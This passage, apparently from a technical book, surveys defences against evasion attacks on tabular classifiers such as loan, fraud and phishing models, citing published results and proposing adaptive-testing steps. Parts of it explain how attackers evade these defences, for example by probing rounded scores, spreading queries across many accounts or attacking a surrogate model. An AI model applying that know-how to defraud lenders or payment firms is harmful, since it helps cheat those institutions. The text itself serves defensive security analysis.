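The credit bureau's record was the safest choice in the last example because borrowers cannot edit it. By the same reasoning, a defender might remove every feature an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues did this on three datasets. The table gives the accuracy on unattacked rows, in percent.

| Data | All features | Only features the attacker can't change | Guessing |
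|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
| Online payments | 75.5 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
| Home loans | 68.0 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

A Twitter bot's owner can buy an older account, likes and retweets. Removing those features from the model stops the attack completely and lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues saw no reason to train a defence. For home loans, they assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 features, and a model using only the other five did little better than guessing.

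They use these figures as a standard for other defences. A hardened model that is less accurate than the model without the alterable features has no advantage, because the simpler model cannot be evaded. Like a certificate, this protection holds whether the attacker has full knowledge or only a surrogate, provided that the list of alterable features is complete and includes calculated columns. If the invented bank removed stated income and stated debt but kept the ratio between them, an applicant could still change his score by lying about either.

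A lender can also use the same information but get it from a different source. For example, salary payments into an applicant's account are harder to invent than an income figure on a form. The lender should rerun its tests after this change, because some applicants can arrange for payments that look like a salary.

### Changing the context of a foundation model

Changing the labelled rows in a tabular foundation model's context can make the model harder to evade without changing its parameters, because its predictions depend on both. Djilani and colleagues divide the context into five parts. They attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as its context, then put the altered rows back with their correct labels and move to the next part. After up to 20 rounds, the context contains many examples of attacked rows. Each attack starts from the original version of a row, so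 repeated attacks cannot push the row past the limit on how much it may change.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models' parameters on attacked rows, which is closer to ordinary adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy against CAA, in percent. The attacker had full access to the hardened model, including its new context. Its budget was 0.5, compared with 0.3 during training.

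| Data and model | No defence | Context hardened with CAA | Context hardened with CAPGD | Parameters fine-tuned with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2 | 75.6 | 31.0 | 22.6 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 30.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 32.2 |

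Hardening the context with CAA worked much better than fine-tuning in every case, and it reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. The largest drop in overall accuracy was 2.1 percentage points, for TabICL on intensive-care data. For TabPFNv2 on loans, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.5%. These figures cover both classes, unlike those from *Tabular Bench*.

The choice of training attack mattered a great deal. When Djilani and colleagues used CAPGD to harden TabPFNv2's context for phishing addresses, the model correctly classified 94.7% of phishing addresses under a CAPGD attack. Under CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, it classified only 25.9% correctly, almost the same as with no defence. Testing the model only with CAPGD would have made it seem nearly immune.

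Djilani and colleagues also prove that, under five assumptions, the repeated changes to the context converge, but this doesn't guarantee that the final context is robust.

The best conventional networks remain stronger on some tasks. In tests on loan data, adversarial training gave TabTransformer a robust accuracy of 69.9% and RLN 63.0%, compared with 41.2% for TabPFNv2. But the foundation models improved on all three datasets, whereas STG and TabNet became useless on loans. A lender may do better with a conventional network if it can train and compare several, but otherwise it may prefer the steadier gains from hardening a foundation model's context.

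Djilani and colleagues expect their defence to work better against attackers who know less, but they report results only for attackers with full access. An attacker using a surrogate could easily obtain the same public foundation model and fill its context with ordinary loans. A bank could test with little effort whether rows that fool that copy also fool a model with a hardened context, since the test needs no new training, only a second context and the attack the bank has already run.

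## Withholding information and detecting attacks

A bank can also make its model harder to learn about, or try to catch altered rows before they do harm. None of the defences below stops every attack.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Return labels instead of scores | How far each change moved the score | Search for the boundary using decisions; attack a surrogate |
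| Limit queries | Most of the target's answers | Submit one row made on a surrogate; use many accounts |
| Keep features secret | The full feature set | Attack a surrogate that uses the fields he knows |
| Choose at random among models | Which model will decide | Find a row that fools most of the models; try again |
| Reject rows that break rules | The use of impossible rows | Submit feasible rows |
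| Flag unusual rows or queries | The chance to submit odd rows unnoticed | Submit rows that resemble ordinary ones |

### Fewer and less informative answers

Hiding the scores stops searches such as MOEVA, but not boundary searches or surrogate attacks.

An attacker can still learn useful information from rounded scores. Suppose the invented bank shows the applicant his score of 0.52 to one decimal place, as 0.5. If he asks for 4,000 euros less or states 2,000 euros less debt, he still sees 0.5, but if he states 800 euros more income, he sees 0.4. After these three queries, he knows which feature to change. He could learn the same thing from a refusal letter that gives "income too low" as the reason.

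How much a query limit helps depends on the data and the model. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of queries MOEVA made per attacked row, and tested it against networks with ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Data and network | Training | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | Ordinary | 61.2 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
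| Phishing, RLN | Adversarial | 83.4 | 56.3 | 40.3 |
| Botnets, VIME | Ordinary | 88.8 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Botnets, VIME | Adversarial | 94.9 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| Loans, RLN | Ordinary | 1.7 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Loans, RLN | Adversarial | 67.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

On phishing addresses, the ordinary network was more robust against an attacker limited to 2,500 queries than the hardened network was against one allowed 40,000. On loans, the limit hardly mattered, because an attacker could defeat the ordinary network with 2,500 queries but could not defeat the hardened one even with 40,000.

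An attacker can get around a per-account query limit by using many accounts. A fraudster with 100 stolen cards and 25 attempts on each has 2,500 queries. Applicants can also pool the answers they receive. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

### Secret features

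An attacker who doesn't know all the features will misjudge the effect of his changes. But some of the protection may come from a hidden feature itself rather than its secrecy. In the earlier loan example, the target penalised any gap between stated and visible income, so the applicant hurt his chances by overstating his income and had to lower his stated debt instead.

Such a feature makes lying about income useless even after the attacker learns about it. If it is kept secret, the attacker only needs some failed attempts to discover it. Simonetto and colleagues don't test secret features separately in any of their ten scenarios, because the attacker always has data with the same columns as the target's.

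### Choosing at random among models

If a system picks a different model for each decision, the attacker can't know which one to fool. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, apply this to random forests. Picking at random helps little if the models all depend on the same features. When they trained an ordinary forest of 100 trees on an email dataset with 57 features, nine features appeared in at least 80% of the trees. Their method gives a lower weight to features that are likely to flip a decision when changed, so the trees rely on a wider range of features. It then draws a random subset of trees for each decision.

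One example is a spam filter made of three small trees. A spammer can fool the first tree by changing one feature. If all three trees vote, he has to change two. If the filter draws the first and second trees and lets a message through only when both accept it, he has to change three. But this last increase comes partly from requiring both trees to agree, which would also block more genuine messages.

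The two changes that win a vote of all three trees still succeed if the filter draws the first and third trees. With three equally likely pairs, the spammer's message gets through a third of the time. If he sends it five times and the filter draws a new pair each time, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. The filter can prevent this by using the same pair for every message from a sender, but a spammer with five accounts would still get five draws. Random choice has another disadvantage for a bank, because two applicants with identical forms can get different decisions.

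### Checking rows against the rules

A rule check hinders attackers who don't know the rules, even though it hides no information, because they waste attempts on rows that the system rejects. In experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, not knowing the rules made surrogate attacks ineffective on loan data but mattered little on phishing URLs.

A rule protects the bank only if an attacker's changes can break it. An applicant's false statements can't break a rule that relates only credit bureau records, or one that always holds because the bank itself calculates a column from the form. A more useful check compares something the applicant states with something he can't easily influence, such as his stated income with his employer's records.

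Strict rules also reject honest customers. The rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from bank marketing data would do this, so a bank that used such rules as a defence would need a person to review the rejected rows.

### Flagging unusual rows

A row can satisfy every rule and still look unlike other rows. Besides the isolation forest, Itzhakev and colleagues tested two other detectors on the altered rows that had fooled their tree-based targets:

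- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row and tries to reconstruct it. It flags a row if the reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary rows.
- The SHAP detector flags a row if any feature's SHAP value, its contribution to the target's decision, lies outside the range found in the training data.

All three compare a row only with ordinary rows of the class the target assigned to it. A fraud that passes as a genuine payment may look normal among frauds but odd among genuine payments.

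The table shows the percentage of altered rows that each method detected. Ranges cover the four targets, and the surrogate attacks are those that changed important features.

| Data and attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, boundary attack | 100 | 50 | 26–100 |
| Twitter, HopSkipJump | Up to about 50 | Up to about 50 | 31–97 |
| Twitter, surrogate | Up to 20 | Up to 25 | 22–100 |
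| Intensive care, boundary attack | 95–97 | 50–78 | 0–29 |
| Intensive care, HopSkipJump | 20–30 | Rarely above 15 | 0–19 |
| Intensive care, surrogate | Below 30 | Below 30 | 0–18 |
| Video, boundary attack | Up to 25 | Up to 25 | 5–67 |
| Video, HopSkipJump | Up to 25 | Up to 25 | 2–88 |
| Video, surrogate | About 0 | About 0 | 0–90 |

The autoencoder's false-alarm rate on ordinary rows ranged from 0.07% to 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class, and Itzhakev and colleagues set the isolation forest to match. At these rates, both detectors missed most of the surrogate attacks, which are also the attacks that query limits don't stop. On the Twitter data, the autoencoder caught altered rows from only one of the two classes. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the original class or the predicted one, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder caught hateful users who passed as ordinary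 ones.

The SHAP detector sometimes caught attacks that the other two missed, but its results depended heavily on the target model. For example, one surrogate attack on the video data used an XGBoost model to rank features. The detector caught 90.3% of the attack's successful rows when the target was a gradient-boosting model and 0.6% when the target was LightGBM.

Itzhakev and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the SHAP detector, and it could be high. If a class has 1,660 training rows, a new ordinary row has about a 2 in 1,661 chance of falling outside their range on any one feature. With 115 features, as in the Twitter data, up to 14% of ordinary rows could set off an alarm.

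The missing rate also makes it hard to judge the benefit of comparing rows within a class. According to Itzhakev and colleagues, comparing this way often more than doubled the SHAP detector's detection rate. For HopSkipJump against a random forest on the video data, the rate rose from 0 to 87.6%. But the range for one class can't be wider than the range for all classes together, so the class-specific detector must flag at least as many rows of every kind, including ordinary ones. Some published figures don't fit this. For one surrogate attack on the same forest, the detection rate fell from 13.8% to 0, which shouldn't be possible if both versions use the lowest and highest values as their limits.

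### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a payment company receives 100,000 rows, 10 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary rows raises 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are attacks. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, or more than nine hours for every attack caught.

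The lowest false-alarm rate that Itzhakev and colleagues measured, 0.07%, would produce about 70 false alerts, and 11% of all alerts would be attacks. The rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be attacks. The company should therefore choose a response that it can afford to apply to many honest customers. Asking 1,000 of them to confirm a payment is a nuisance, but blocking their cards could cost more than the attacks.

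### Flagging sequences of queries

A query attack may be easier to recognise from a series of rows than from any single row. The seven forms in the loan applicant's boundary search lay on one line, and HopSkipJump submits hundreds of small variations on one row. A monitor could compare each new row with the same customer's recent ones and count how many are nearly identical.

Monitoring for series of similar rows can also flag honest customers, for example those who try several loan amounts to see what they can afford. A tester should measure how many queries the attacker can make before the first alert, and how many honest customers trigger one. The attacker can respond by spreading his queries over several accounts or mixing them with unrelated ones. A surrogate attack that submits only one row leaves no series to detect. Itzhakev and colleagues tested their detectors only on single rows,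 so their rates don't apply to this kind of monitoring.

### The dispute over secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that an attacker who knows less usually does less damage. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tested this for one fact, whether the target has a defence such as adversarial training, using nine surrogate attacks and 181 image models. Attacks did more damage when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, so a defender can gain by not revealing whether the target is defended.

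The gain was much larger against undefended targets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of these targets by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate did better than undefended ones, but only by about 5 points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended therefore does better on average with an undefended surrogate, unless he is more than about 91% sure that it is. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different surrogates. If a similar pattern held for tables, a bank with a defended model would gain little by hiding the defense from an attacker who could guess it. But image attacks can change every pixel, so these results don't show how large the effect would be on a loan form.

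The usual objection to withholding information is that an attacker can get around it with a surrogate model, as happened with the loan and phishing models of Simonetto and colleagues. Secrets can also leak, and a bank that relies on one may not notice the leak.

Another objection, from Ghalme and colleagues, is that secrecy can make the bank's own decisions worse. Their field, strategic classification, studies decision rules that people respond to by changing their features. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone who earns at least 3,000 euros, and every applicant can overstate his income by up to 400. The bank therefore requires a stated income of 3,400. If applicants know this, everyone who earns at least 3,000 can meet the requirement and nobody else can, so every decision is correct.

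If the bank hides the limit and applicants believe it is 3,300, good borrowers who earn between 3,000 and 3,300 state 3,300, those who earn between 3,300 and 3,400 tell the truth, and the bank refuses them all. An error of 100 euros in the applicants' guess makes the bank refuse good borrowers across a 400-euro range of incomes. If applicants believe the limit is 3,500, good borrowers who earn less than 3,100 think they can't reach it and don't try, so the bank loses them too.

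Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error rate when it is hidden minus its error rate when it is public. They prove that everyone whose outcome changes would be approved under the public rule and refused under the hidden one, so secrecy raises the error rate whenever this group's share of applicants is more than twice the public rule's error rate. For example, if the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 14%, secrecy corrects errors for at most 5% of applicants and creates new ones for at least 9%, so the price of opacity is at least 4 percentage points.

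One experiment tested the effect of hiding a lender's decision rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw some of the lender's past decisions and trained a model on them. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and led it to refuse roughly half of the good applicants it would otherwise have approved. When they had seen 4,096 decisions, accuracy was still about 4 points lower. The correct labels were Prosper's own risk ratings, not records of repayment.

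The result depends on how the lender sets its rule. In the experiment, the lender makes the rule stricter because it expects good applicants to exaggerate too. If honest borrowers tell the truth, the limit of 3,400 euros turns away those who earn between 3,000 and 3,400, whether or not it is public. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced errors, and showed that a lender who can predict what applicants believe can train its model accordingly. The objection also applies less to fraud detection, because honest cardholders don't adjust their payments to satisfy the detector.

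*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who can't see a lender's current rule and respond to a weighted average of its past rules instead. It proves that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case bound on the lender's mistakes. One possible factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how much weight older rules keep, so the factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. The bound doesn't estimate how many mistakes a lender would actually make.

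A bank can also reveal part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), an institution publishes several possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, a firm might announce that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both are ready for either test, while those who are good at only one may find it too much work to prepare for the other. Adding rules to the list discourages more people from changing their features, but it also makes things harder for qualified people who need to make a change. The best list therefore usually includes several rules but not all the possible ones. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a similar scheme in which the institution releases information gradually, so that qualified people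 can pass but others learn too little to game the rule.

Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people make a change only if it would work under every published rule. This assumption may suit a job candidate, but a fraudster with many cards can risk some failed attempts. If the company publishes two equally likely rules and he can easily satisfy one of them, half of his attempts will succeed.

### Testing with an adaptive attacker

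An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. To check a defence, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Attack the system with and without the defence, using the same rows, attacks and budgets.
2. Redesign the attack to get around the defence, and run it again.
3. List everything the defence keeps secret, such as scores, features, rules or the detector's settings.
4. Reveal one secret to the attacker, rerun the attack and record robust accuracy. Hide it again before revealing the next.
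5. Reveal the secrets in combination, and finally all of them at once.
6. Report how many ordinary rows the defence refuses or flags.

The second step depends on the defence. If the bank hides its scores, the tester should use boundary searches and surrogates trained on labels. If it chooses among models at random, he should look for rows that fool as many of the models as possible, submit each one repeatedly and report how often it gets through. If it uses a detector, he should count an attack as successful only if the target makes the wrong decision and the detector raises no alert. MOEVA could treat the detector's anomaly score as a fourth objective.

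In a hypothetical test on 100 frauds, an ordinary attack fools the target classifier on 60, but the detector catches 45 of those, so 15 get through. An attack redesigned to avoid the detector fools the classifier on 40, and the detector catches 5 of those, so 35 get through. A tester who ran only the first attack would underestimate the number of frauds that get through by more than half. Itzhakev and colleagues did not design their attacks to avoid the detectors, so their detection rates may overstate how well the detectors work against an attacker who knows about them.

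Testing a model by revealing secrets to the attacker one at a time can also mislead, because some secrets help an attacker much more in combination. In the loan experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, RLN kept most of its accuracy against an attacker who had its weights and training data, but almost none when the attacker also had the rules. A bank that had tested RLN with only the weights and data revealed would have concluded that it could withstand the leak.

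The tester should also note how quickly the bank could replace each secret. The bank can retrain a detector or redraw its random models soon after a leak, but to replace a secret feature it has to find another that predicts default equally well.
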